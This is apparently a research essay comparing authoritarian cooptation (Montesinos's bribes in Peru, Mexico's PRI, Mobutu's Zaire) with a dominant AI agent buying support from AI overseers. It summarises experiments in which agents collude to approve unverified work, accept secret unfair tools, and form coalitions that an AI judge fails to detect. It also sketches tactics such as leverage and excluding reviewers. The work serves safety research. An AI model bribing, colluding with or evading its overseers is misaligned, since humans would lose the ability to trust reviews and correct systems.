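All these studies observe the benefit and the ruler's survival, but not what the recipient did in return. York and Tavana partly address this with about 150,000 recorded votes from the whole history of Kuwait's National Assembly. The government votes there too, so they could see how often each member sided with it. Members did so more often when they received economic benefits and when the government made concessions on policy. This is good evidence that benefits buy cooperation in Kuwait, but it doesn't show that they keep the government in power. An open vote may also be easier to buy than silence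 about a plot.

For AI overseers, votes are a better model of what to measure than regime survival, because a developer can compare an overseer's verdicts before and after it receives extra computing time without waiting for the whole system to fail.

### Cooptation and the kind of repression

Coopting opponents shows a ruler who they are, though it could also make force against them unnecessary. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, found that dictators who coopt through parties and a legislature rely less on censorship and similar restrictions and more on torture and political imprisonment. They reason that these institutions draw opponents out of the general public, so the ruler can watch them and judge their popularity. He then has less need for broad restrictions, which annoy everybody. But the opponents he has brought in may use their positions to build a following,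 which gives him more reason to repress them individually.

In *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, Rivera (2017) looked at parties and legislatures separately in non-democracies from 1976 to 2007. Elected legislatures were associated with less repression and opposition parties with more. Where opposition parties existed, repression was lower if there was also an elected legislature. This fits his view that parties help opponents organise while a legislature helps settle conflicts.

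The two studies agree that cooptation doesn't reliably end violence against opponents, but they disagree about legislatures. Bove and Rivera's figures fit Rivera's, since autocracies with an elected legislature averaged 0.18 purges a year and those without any legislature averaged 0.34. That count comes from *New York Times* reports and combines opponents inside and outside the regime, so it can't show whether the ruler had previously coopted the victims. The claim that coopted rivals face special danger therefore has some support but remains unsettled.

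### Fewer coups, more civil wars

According to Meng and colleagues, scholars of authoritarian stability usually think that sharing power protects a ruler, while scholars of civil war and the military tend to think it endangers him by arming a rival.

In *The Enemy Within* (2011), Philip Roessler combined data on which African ethnic groups held a share of central power with his own records of the ethnicity of people who led coups and rebellions. Rulers who excluded a rival group instead of coopting it lowered the risk that its members would stage a coup, but raised the risk that they would start a civil war. Roessler argues that exclusion can be rational for a ruler because a coup can remove him overnight, while a rebel army has to fight its way to the capital.

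Manda (2024), in *Minority Presidents, Coups, Civil Wars and Patronage in Africa*, tries to explain why African presidents from ethnic minorities face as many coup attempts as presidents from the largest group, but fewer successful ones. Manda argues that minority presidents accept a higher risk of civil war to improve their odds of surviving a coup, and appoint more people from their own group to the cabinet. Manda expects this favouritism to be weaker in agriculture, finance and defence, where other elites and the public would notice it most.

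These findings make a low number of coups hard to interpret. A ruler may have coopted the people around him or driven his enemies into the countryside, and a study that counts only coups would treat both as success. A dominant AI agent might face a similar choice with a troublesome reviewer. Excluding the reviewer from the shared workspace would prevent it from interfering directly, but it would then have nothing to lose by reporting to the principal.

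### Parties that die with their founders

Ruling parties seem less durable than Gandhi and Przeworski's results might suggest. Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), a book on when dictators accept real limits on their power, found that most authoritarian ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of the leader who founded them. Many of them were apparently little more than the leader's personal following. Such a party can distribute jobs for twenty years without giving anyone a claim that will still be honoured once the founder is gone.

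*State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships* (Ezrow and Frantz, 2011) finds, in data on postwar dictatorships, that regimes with parties and legislatures were better able to withstand a change of leader. This and the previous finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose 30% of regimes with a party and 15% of regimes without one survive the founder's exit. Having a party then doubles a regime's chances, but most regimes with parties still collapse. A regime can also outlive its party if the successor founds a new one.

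Meng's figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept a ruler's offer, because it concerns the body that is supposed to keep the promise. An AI reviewer that relies on a dominant agent for computing time faces a similar risk, since it may lose that time if the developer replaces the agent with a new model.

### Institutions that rulers choose for themselves

Rulers decide whether to have a party or a legislature, and whatever leads them to have one may also affect how long they stay in power. Thomas Pepinsky made this objection in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014), a review of three books on dominant parties. He argued that the institutions may only reflect deeper political and economic relations. If a ruler has a strong party because landowners and generals already support him, their support keeps him in power and the party is a by-product of it.

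A made-up example shows how much trouble this can cause. Let half of all rulers be secure, with a 5% risk of losing power in a given year, and half insecure, with a 20% risk. Legislatures have no effect at all, but 80% of the secure rulers open one and only 20% of the insecure ones do. The average risk is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

for rulers with a legislature and 17% for rulers without one. That is close to the 8% and 19% in Gandhi and Przeworski's data, and the legislature did nothing to produce it.

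Gandhi and Przeworski anticipated this problem. Their method adjusts for the threat each ruler faced, and they treat a ruler with too few parties as having made a mistake. They state in a note that this assumes no other cause of survival is connected with a ruler's institutions once the measured threat is accounted for. They argue that if these rulers had known something researchers don't, and so hadn't made a mistake, they would have lasted as long as everyone else. This argument covers well-informed rulers, but not a ruler who has no party because he is too weak to build one. Such a ruler hasn't miscalculated, and he would probably fall early anyway.

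The bias can also make cooptation look less effective than it is. If rulers abandon institutions once they are strong enough, as in Boix and Svolik's model, the most secure rulers are among those without a council or legislature, and comparing averages understates how much institutions help other rulers. Economic growth has the opposite effect, making cooptation look more effective than it is. Gerschewski thinks autocracies depend on economic performance more than researchers often assume, and growth also gives a ruler more to hand out. Bove and Rivera therefore included growth in their model and found fewer coups where it was higher.

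Later studies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bove and Rivera's delays show that the legislature often came before the quiet years. But a ruler who was secure three years ago was probably secure when he opened the legislature, so the delays can't show whether the quiet came from the legislature or from his existing security. Bove and Rivera also added each country's average on every variable to the model, which helps to account for lasting differences such as colonial history, but not for a ruler's position improving from one year to the next. York and Tavana avoid some of the difficulty by following votes inside one assembly, but even there the government may give most to the members it already expects to win over.

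Handing out benefits by lottery would separate their effects from those of the recipients' earlier leanings. Dictators haven't agreed to do this, but researchers can do it with AI agents. If an experimenter gives extra computing time to reviewers chosen at random, earlier leanings can't explain a difference between their verdicts and those of other reviewers beyond what chance would produce.

### When cooptation goes with stability or failure

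In the table below, strong support means that an association is large and holds across many countries or in several tests. The proposed explanation for a strong association can still be wrong, and Pepinsky's objection applies to every row to some degree.

| Condition | What it goes with | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition is organised and the ruler admits parties to a legislature | Longer tenure | Strong as an association; Gandhi and Przeworski can't rule out that weak rulers lack parties |
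| The legislature is elected and purges are rare | Fewer successful coups | Strong for the direction, weaker for the size Bove and Rivera report |
| The ruler adds cabinet posts | Longer tenure and fewer coups | Moderate; Arriola's evidence is from Africa only |
| Benefits go to urban consumers and neglect rural elites | More coups | Limited; it rests on *Rethinking Coup Risk* and on Africa |
| The ruler shuts rival groups out of power | Fewer coups but more civil wars | Moderate; Roessler's finding and Manda's argument agree, both on Africa |
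| The party depends on its founder | Collapse when the founder goes | Moderate; Meng shows that most parties end this way, but not what would have saved them |
| Opponents hold positions where the ruler can watch them | More torture and imprisonment | Disputed between Frantz and Kendall-Taylor and Rivera |

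## Case histories of regimes that bought support

Regime statistics show how long rulers lasted, but not what they offered each supporter or why the supporter kept the bargain. Records from Peru, Mexico and Zaire include some of this information. In Peru, a spy chief kept receipts for his bribes. Mexico's ruling party rewarded its members mostly with careers, while Zaire's president handed out posts and took them back.

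### Peru: a price for each overseer

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 without an established party behind him. He came to depend on Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service. Peru still had courts, elections, an opposition in Congress and a private press, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them. He demanded signed receipts and had many of his negotiations filmed. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

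| Overseer | Usual bribe per month | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes for a majority |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

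The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records don't show how often Montesinos paid them and give no amounts for some. But television received so much more than judges that the missing data couldn't change which got more. The biggest channel alone received about five times as much as all the opposition legislators together.

McMillan and Zoido explain the gap mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides, two more than he needed, and five others to stay in their parties as informants. He could do without any one of the twelve, so none could hold out for much more. In the lower courts, he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But a single popular television channel could expose him to the whole country even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could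 demand a large share of what silence was worth to him.

Television also helped citizens act together. A Peruvian who learned of a government crime had little reason to protest unless many others seemed likely to join in. When the crime was reported on television, viewers learned of it and knew that everyone else had too. Judges and legislators also relied on television to reach the public. Once Montesinos controlled the news, an honest judge would have struggled to expose a corrupt colleague.

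Wealth probably explains part of the gap, because the owners of the television channels were rich and a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. But McMillan and Zoido point out that the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to buy. The prices also reflect Montesinos's beliefs, which could be wrong. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, but its owners also controlled the cable channel that later helped bring him down.

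Among AI overseers, the nearest equivalent to a television channel is an overseer that can take evidence straight to the principal. A dominant agent might buy enough votes on a review panel with few resources, as Montesinos did in Congress, and still have to spend most of its resources on one monitor that can report directly to a human.

### How Montesinos enforced his deals

No court would enforce these bargains, so Montesinos had to make it costly to break them. His contract with Channel 2, signed in November 1999, gave him control of its news for $500,000 a month, payable in advance. In return, the channel signed a letter of credit for the same amount, which Montesinos held as a deposit in case it cheated and would burn once it had done what he wanted that month. Under the contract, he also owed a penalty of 1% a day for late payment, rising to 5% after a week, but the channel probably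 couldn't have collected it because he kept the only copy of the contract.

Montesinos also checked that he was getting the coverage he paid for. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock, and by his own account he met the television owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news. He paid legislators in monthly instalments, so they would lose future income if they defected. They could also haggle, and one who was offered five thousand dollars a month asked for twenty thousand and got it. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left recipients with a profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him.

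The videos gave Montesinos a further hold on the people he bribed. Anyone who denounced him would also expose their own crime, because the tapes showed them taking the cash. The tapes also protected Montesinos from President Fujimori, who risked their release by dismissing him. The arrangement was partly blackmail, and once a judge had taken several payments, it would have been difficult to say whether greed or fear kept him loyal. A log of past dealings could give a dominant AI agent the same hold over an overseer.

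The government could coerce owners instead of bribing them, but this provoked opposition at home and abroad. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later told a reporter that he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes, more than the channel's next owners received in three years. In 1997, the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which by law he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Crowds demonstrated in Lima, the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning the government, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court held a hearing on the case. The owners of other channels could see that the government would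 not want to repeat this, which strengthened their bargaining position.

### One tape and one unbought channel

On 14 September 2000, the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played a video at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to join the government side. Nobody knows how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Montesinos warned the television owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," and ordered them to play the story down.

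Channel N, a cable outlet with only tens of thousands of viewers, showed the tape over and over. Montesinos had never bribed it, perhaps because he thought it too small to matter or because its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell. The channels he had bribed then began to show the tape too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Kouri went on television to say that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos, the head of the secret police, which probably spread the story further. The regime soon collapsed, Fujimori and Montesinos fled the country, and more than 1,400 people faced criminal charges.

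Channel N was too small to inform the country alone, but it made the other channels' silence nearly useless to Montesinos, because they could no longer hide what he had been paying them to help conceal. His tapes also became a much weaker threat once people expected his whole network of accomplices to fall. The records that had kept them obedient for years then gave prosecutors the evidence against him.

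Montesinos still had money. According to his bookkeeper, $8 million to $9 million a month was flowing into the intelligence service by 2000, more than twice what he was paying judges, legislators and television channels together. The government also had problems besides the tape. Many people believed Fujimori had rigged that year's election, and the economy had grown by an average of only 1.2% a year since 1998. The tape might have had less effect on a more popular government.

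### Mexico: paying in careers

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors held Mexico's presidency from 1929 to 2000. According to *Why Dominant Parties Lose*, a book by the political scientist Kenneth Greene, they also won every governorship until 1989 and kept their majority in Congress until 1997. Plutarco Elías Calles founded the party to stop the warlords of the Mexican revolution from fighting over the presidency.

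Magaloni argues that party members stay loyal in the hope of better posts. If so, loyalty is worth more to them the longer they expect the party to rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has an even chance of getting a post in each six-year term. A post is worth 10 in the next term and 20% more in each term after that, but the official discounts a post's value by 40% for each term of waiting. Loyalty is worth about 10.7 if the party will rule forever, but only 5.2 if it will rule for two more terms. An official who could gain 8 by conspiring would stay loyal only if they expected the party to rule for at least five more terms.

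A party can therefore lose support even while it hands out every post it promised. Magaloni argues that electoral dictatorships try to win by huge margins partly to convince ambitious insiders that leaving would be foolish. A dominant AI agent that decides which agents get future work could likewise keep the support of overseers without giving them anything now, as long as they expect it to keep making those decisions.

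Greene's *Creating Competition* (2007) puts more weight on money. State-owned companies in Mexico had large and poorly supervised budgets, and public employees owed their jobs to the ruling party, the PRI, so few of them would stop it from using public funds. The party could give supporters jobs and favours, and businesses paid it for protection from competition. In 1994, 43% of the voters with the lowest opinion of its economic record still planned to vote for it.

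This wealth also weakened opposition parties without the PRI having to bribe their members. Politicians who mainly wanted office joined the PRI because they had little chance of winning in another party. That left the opposition to people who disagreed with the government strongly enough to accept years of defeat and sometimes harassment. Their views were further from those of the average voter, so their parties kept losing.

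From the mid-1980s, the government sold off much of what it owned, and state companies' share of the economy fell from 22.3% in 1983 to 5.5% in 2000. The PRI's share of campaign spending fell from 72% in 1994 to 38% in 2000, when the party lost the presidency. Greene surveyed 1,470 leaders and activists from the three main parties in 1999 and found that people who had joined the opposition in the PRI's richest years held more extreme views than those who joined later. The opposition also attracted more careerists over time. In the conservative National Action Party, about half of those who had joined in the 1970s wanted to run for office, compared with nearly 60% of those who joined in the 1990s.

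This is fairly good evidence that money shaped who opposed the PRI, but it has weaknesses. Greene asked members about their views in 1999, not when they joined, and the size of the state sector is only a rough guide to how much the party could take from it. His statistical models account for only 10% to 12% of the differences in members' views. Part of the fall in the PRI's share of spending also came from new campaign laws, which gave public money to the opposition.

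Greene disputes the common view that the debt crisis of 1982 caused the party's defeat. He accepts that the crisis turned voters against the PRI, but points out that the state's role in the economy kept growing until 1984 and that the party then held the presidency for sixteen more years. The economic reforms also split the party. A left-wing faction walked out in 1987 and ran its own presidential candidate the next year. Because elections were legal, unhappy insiders could leave and run against the party, as Magaloni's theory predicts. The PRI was losing patronage and facing stronger competitors at about the same time, so nobody can say how long it would have lasted with only one of these problems.

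### Zaire: posts that never lasted

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. Mexico changed its presidents on a fixed schedule, whereas Mobutu kept the presidency and rotated the officials under him. The Los Angeles Times' *A U.S Policy Cornerstone Is Made Rubble in Africa* (1986) follows the career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond, a politician who became foreign minister in 1972 and later political director of the only legal party. Mobutu had him sentenced to death in 1977, pardoned him a year later, and afterwards made him foreign minister again and then prime minister. In 1981, Nguza went into exile, where he published *Mobutu, the Sickness of Zaire*. He returned in 1985 praising Mobutu, who named him ambassador to Washington the next year.

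Because Mobutu could take away a post at any time, its holder had little chance to build an independent following. Disgraced ministers also had reason to hope for forgiveness, because others had received it. Office paid well, too. Members of the party's Central Committee earned about $108,000 a year, while doctors in the public health service earned about $3,000. But Magaloni, discussing the economist Gordon Tullock's work on dictators, objects that moving officials around makes plotting harder without reducing their reasons to plot. Nguza's years in exile support her objection, although one remarkable career can't show how Mobutu treated everyone else.

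Mobutu also reduced his own income by the way he rewarded supporters. In 1973, he seized mostly foreign-owned farms and businesses and gave them to associates, few of whom knew how to run them. Agriculture supplied 28% of export earnings when he took power and about 6% in 1990 (Reno 1997, *Sovereignty and Personal Rule in Zaire*). This decline left him dependent on minerals and on foreign governments that valued him as an ally against communism. Those governments cut their support when the Cold War ended. By Reno's figures, the country's main recorded exports and foreign aid fell from $3.2 billion in 1990 to $1.1 billion in 1993, with copper exports alone falling from $892 million to $136 million.

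Mobutu never controlled all of that money, and the figures leave out some smuggling. But the fall was too steep for him to make up by taking a larger share. The president's office already received 80% of government spending in 1990, and it received 95% in 1992. Many soldiers went unpaid and drifted away, and the army shrank from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 20,000.

Mobutu's clients then found that their posts were valuable even without him. A general in charge of the Civil Guard ran gold and diamond mines in the east, and the commander of the presidential guard exported cobalt to Zambia. Nguza reappeared with a separatist party in the copper province of Shaba. Their outside options had improved because Mobutu had rewarded them partly with authority, which they could still use after the cash stopped. A dominant AI agent would run the same risk if it rewarded reviewers with passwords or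 permissions instead of extra computing time, which is easier to cut off.

Even so, Mobutu lasted for several years after the money began to run out. He let his former clients compete for mines and trade routes, so they feared one another more than they feared him, and some still asked for his protection. He also played hundreds of new parties off against each other and went through seven prime ministers in seven years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle* (1997). France took him back as an ally during the Rwandan crisis of 1994. Rebels under Laurent Kabila drove him out in May 1997. McNulty (1999), in *The collapse of Zaire*, attributes the collapse to an unprecedented combination of causes. The shortage of money better explains why Mobutu's supporters stopped obeying him than when he fell.

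### Comparing the three

| | Peru | Mexico | Zaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Secret intelligence budget, other ministries and illegal business | State companies, public jobs and payments from business | Minerals, foreign aid and seized firms |
| Credibility of future payment | Instalments, deposits and shared guilt | High while the party controlled careers and seemed likely to last | Low, since it depended on Mobutu's favour and income |
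| Recipients' alternatives | Poor for most judges and legislators, better for television owners | Poor until the opposition became competitive | Exile at first, later private mining and smuggling |
| Exposure | Brought the regime down | Gradual, as campaign finance became more open | Did little while foreign allies still needed Mobutu |

The cases in the table can't establish that credible promises kept the PRI in power for so long, because Mexico differed from the other two countries in too many ways. They also can't show how often cooptation works. All three regimes eventually fell, and outsiders can read the receipts from Peru because the regime there fell. Any similar network whose records never leaked is missing from the comparison. The amounts for Montesinos's bribes come from one briber in one country, and some rest on his own word or his bookkeeper's.

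The contrast in exposure still shows that publicity alone isn't enough. During his exile in the early 1980s, Nguza described Mobutu's thefts to committees of the US Congress, yet by 1986 the United States was drawing closer to Zaire because it wanted Mobutu's help against the Marxist government in neighbouring Angola. The Kouri tape gave Peruvians proof of corruption they had long suspected in their government, and they had no comparable reason to overlook it. Whether an AI overseer's report of a bribe has any effect likewise depends on who receives it. A company that relies heavily on the dominant agent's work may, like the United States, prefer not to act on the report.

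## Experiments on AI agents that gain by approving each other's work

Experimenters can save the record of two AI agents' dealings and resume it many times with one thing changed. Nobody can rerun the last years of Mobutu's rule this way, with the money stopped earlier, to see which of his clients would have stayed loyal. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used this method on pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work for a reward.

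### A rule that the agents can't follow

The experiment uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, have identical roles and play a series of episodes. In Cahyono's version, each agent tests a short computer program and records whether it has a bug. The two then exchange messages about their work, and each accepts or rejects the other's. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log, which records every step of the work. A log is between 2,000 and 24,000 characters long, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so both agents have to reject everything to follow the rule.

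The scoring, however, favors accepting each other's work. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. Suppose each agent does its task properly 90% of the time. Each then earns an average of 18 points per episode if both always accept, compared with 2 if both always reject.

Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed openly to ignore the rule, while in others one agent privately decided that a summary was good enough. This collusion is mild, because most of the work the agents approve is sound and the operator's scoring rewards them for approving it. The agents also don't have to offer each other anything in return for approval, since each gains by approving even if its partner always rejects.

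### After the reward stops

Cahyono used three models from different developers: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In 450 episodes without any reward, no pair accepted each other's work. With the reward, pairs took three to seven episodes on average, depending on the model, to reach their second mutual acceptance. Cahyono saved each history at that point, 15 per model and 45 in all, and continued it under different conditions, usually for five more episodes. The study includes 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

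| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
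| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Agents in the third row read at the start of each episode that "rewards are no longer paid", but most kept accepting. The notice lowered GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate in only 8 of its 15 histories. When the instruction to maximise reward was also removed, the rate was 59%. One Gemini agent wrote in its private reasoning that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", and then accepted.

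Cahyono cut some histories short before the first mutual acceptance, so that they consisted mostly of rejections, and then changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents then accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't just repeating their earlier ones.

The figures for agents who knew about the stop may not apply to other tasks. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of testing code, both agents accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in only 1 of 25 after a notice. That comparison comes from five histories. Cahyono also continued the experiment only with pairs that had begun colluding within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

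### Penalties and new partners

Deducting 10 points for each acceptance without a complete log had no statistically significant effect. But the deduction was too small to make collusion unprofitable. If each agent does its task properly 90% of the time, each still earns 8 points after the deduction when both accept, compared with 2 when both reject. An agent could earn 10 by rejecting while its partner kept accepting, but the partner might then start rejecting too. The deduction would have to exceed 16 points for each agent to earn more when both follow the rule.

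When Cahyono added an audit message that named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate dropped to 19% and was lower in all 15 histories than with the reward alone. The other two models changed much less. The deduction was the same size with or without the message, so GPT-6-Luna seems to have responded mainly to the explanation.

The effect of replacing one agent depended on the reward. Without a reward, the newcomer never accepted its partner's work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The rates for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had been 88% and 100% with the old partner, so the newcomer had some influence. Telling the remaining agent about the replacement did not change GPT-6-Luna's rate.

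When a newcomer replaced one agent in a colluding pair and the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to collude too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer. If a company replaces one of two compromised reviewers but keeps the scoring that compromised them, the replacement could soon be compromised too.

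### What the agents remember

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history. Removing only the earlier messages stopped collusion in GPT-6-Luna pairs and lowered Gemini's collusion rate to 45%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. Deleting only the agents' private reflections made little difference for any of the models.

In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the reward stopped without notice and each agent could remember only its last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes left memory, and from the fifth episode onwards neither agent accepted anything. With full memories, both agents in the same pairs still accepted in 72% of episodes, even ten episodes after the reward stopped. For this model, approval without the reward depended on remembering the rewarded episodes, and memories of the unrewarded ones were not enough to sustain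 it.

Cahyono also fixed the rule so that it let complete logs through, and then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. So agents that had spent several episodes approving summaries with little scrutiny still rejected bad work when they could see the faults.

### Habit or loyalty

Cahyono's notice comes close to a test of lasting loyalty, because the agents could expect no more payment. On code tasks, most of them passed, which the formal models of cooptation would not have predicted.

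The agents also supported newcomers, so their support wasn't tied to a particular partner. They didn't lie for their partners in a further test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said no. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without a log, but none of their 60 answers to the auditor was a lie. In another test, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it because he had accepted her last one. Alice accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

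Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had come to believe that a summary is enough evidence. This belief might be more useful to a dominant agent than loyalty, because a reviewer that learned it while it was rewarded would go on accepting the dominant agent's summaries after the rewards stopped, although it would accept everyone else's too. But Cahyono's agents gave up nothing by accepting summaries once the reward had stopped. An overseer that could earn a reward for reporting would lose it by staying silent, and these experiments don't show whether it would keep accepting summaries in that case.

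### Choosing an unfair advantage

Collusion in the verification game usually develops over several episodes. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents a secret advantage outright and told them it was unfair to the other players. One of their two games was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down and state what the cards are, and the next player may challenge the claim. An agent could accept a private channel to a partner, or secret hints that advised both partners not to challenge each other's suspected bluffs. An agent that follows the hints is like an overseer that stays silent. The advantage took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

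Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer that mentioned the unfairness. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A dominant agent would choose its own wording, so a model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is poor evidence that it would refuse a real one.

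Claude's refusals are also hard to interpret because it turned down fair tools that were open to all players. Qwen accepted the fair tools every time, so it distinguished them from the unfair ones. Accepting an unfair tool may not mean much either, because Liar's Bar is a game about deception and the agents were told to survive and score points. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel.

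Claude's refusals prevented many of the alliances. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 picked Claude in at least 95% of the cases where they accepted the hints. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. A dominant agent that needs a particular reviewer's approval could be blocked in the same way, but one that can choose among several reviewers can avoid this by approaching the most willing.

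### Coalitions within a team

Agents that are supposed to share a goal can also favour each other at the team's expense. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with nineteen models on tasks such as dividing software work and moving hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. They compared each agent's result with the best it could have achieved given what the others did, and checked whether the two agents came closer to their best than the rest of the team did to theirs.

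The pair's advantage grew with eleven of the nineteen models. This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because eleven or more would improve about 32% of the time if the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to move either way. The channel also gave the pair extra room to communicate, which could have helped it without ill intent. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage grew with fifteen models. Fifteen or more would improve by chance only about 1% of the time.

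The agents' messages to each other were a poor guide to their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then took ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without writing anything that an AI judge considered suspicious. In the secret-channel test without instructions to collude, the judge's suspicion rose by at least one point on a five-point scale for only two models. A company that searches reviewers' messages for signs of a deal would therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real favours.

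Control over resources made coalitions much more effective. In the hospital task, one agent distributed supplies to the departments. Coalitions that included this agent and tried to benefit themselves fell short of their best possible result by 0.02 to 0.08. Coalitions of departments alone fell short by 0.20 to 0.32 when they tried to benefit themselves without hurting the hospital's overall result. This suggests that a dominant agent that divides a computing budget would be a valuable ally, although the experimenters had told these coalitions to collude.

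Nakamura and colleagues also had colluding agents present their actions as favours and then ask for something in return. This sometimes helped the coalition, but in the worst case it nearly tripled the coalition's shortfall because its members all went after the same attractive task. Giving other agents bad advice disguised as help worked more consistently. But the favours were only claims made in conversation, and real transfers of resources might have worked better.

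### Deposits that colluders forfeit

The bribery models imply that a principal can break up a conspiracy by making it profitable for one member to report the rest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tried this with ten simulated robots controlled by language models. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins and gets it back if it behaves honestly. An agent that reports a conspiracy before it does damage receives the other members' deposits. It has to put down a second deposit with its report, and loses that if the accused agents don't go on to behave as it said they would. With *n* conspirators and a deposit of *D*, a report earns

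(*n* − 1) · *D*,

and is worth making if this is more than the reporter would gain from the conspiracy.

Each completed task paid 100. Without a deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models' random variation switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. With high random variation, collusion fell close to zero in all three tested models only at a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000, roughly half of the about 7,000 an honest agent earned over a whole run.

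Liu and colleagues' guarantee would require a much larger deposit. It covers the worst case, in which two conspirators take all the work, and sets the deposit at half the total profit from all tasks. With 1,000 tasks and no costs, that would be 50,000. The models stopped colluding at much smaller deposits, perhaps because the conspiracies they could form were less profitable or because they behave cautiously when a prompt mentions penalties. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, might need a larger deposit.

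The threat of losing a deposit deterred collusion less when there was no reward for reporting. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward, collusion rose with all three models, and at a deposit of 4,000 DeepSeek's rate was back up to 53%. Anonymous reporting also reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, 63% of DeepSeek agents colluded when reports were anonymous and 85% when they weren't.

Anonymity matters because conspirators can demand deposits of their own, which a member would lose by reporting. If the conspirators can't tell who reported, they don't know whose deposit to keep. Liu and colleagues calculate that an outsider would have a one in ten chance of guessing the informer among ten agents, but the conspirators know who was involved in the plan. A dominant agent that has bribed only one reviewer would know who reported it, so anonymity would do little to protect that reviewer.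 The reviewer would also need something to lose, such as a computing budget that the company supplies and can take back.

### When one agent pays another

Liu and colleagues also tested the scheme on two real robot arms and a small robot car. Each arm's goal was to collect as many of the two red blocks as it could. Before the deposit scheme applied, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to get in the other arm's way, and the car invited both arms to bid, looking for the best price. The experimenters had given the agents competing goals but hadn't told them to bribe or hold an auction. The car could block an arm, though it wasn't an overseer. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't report how often it happened.

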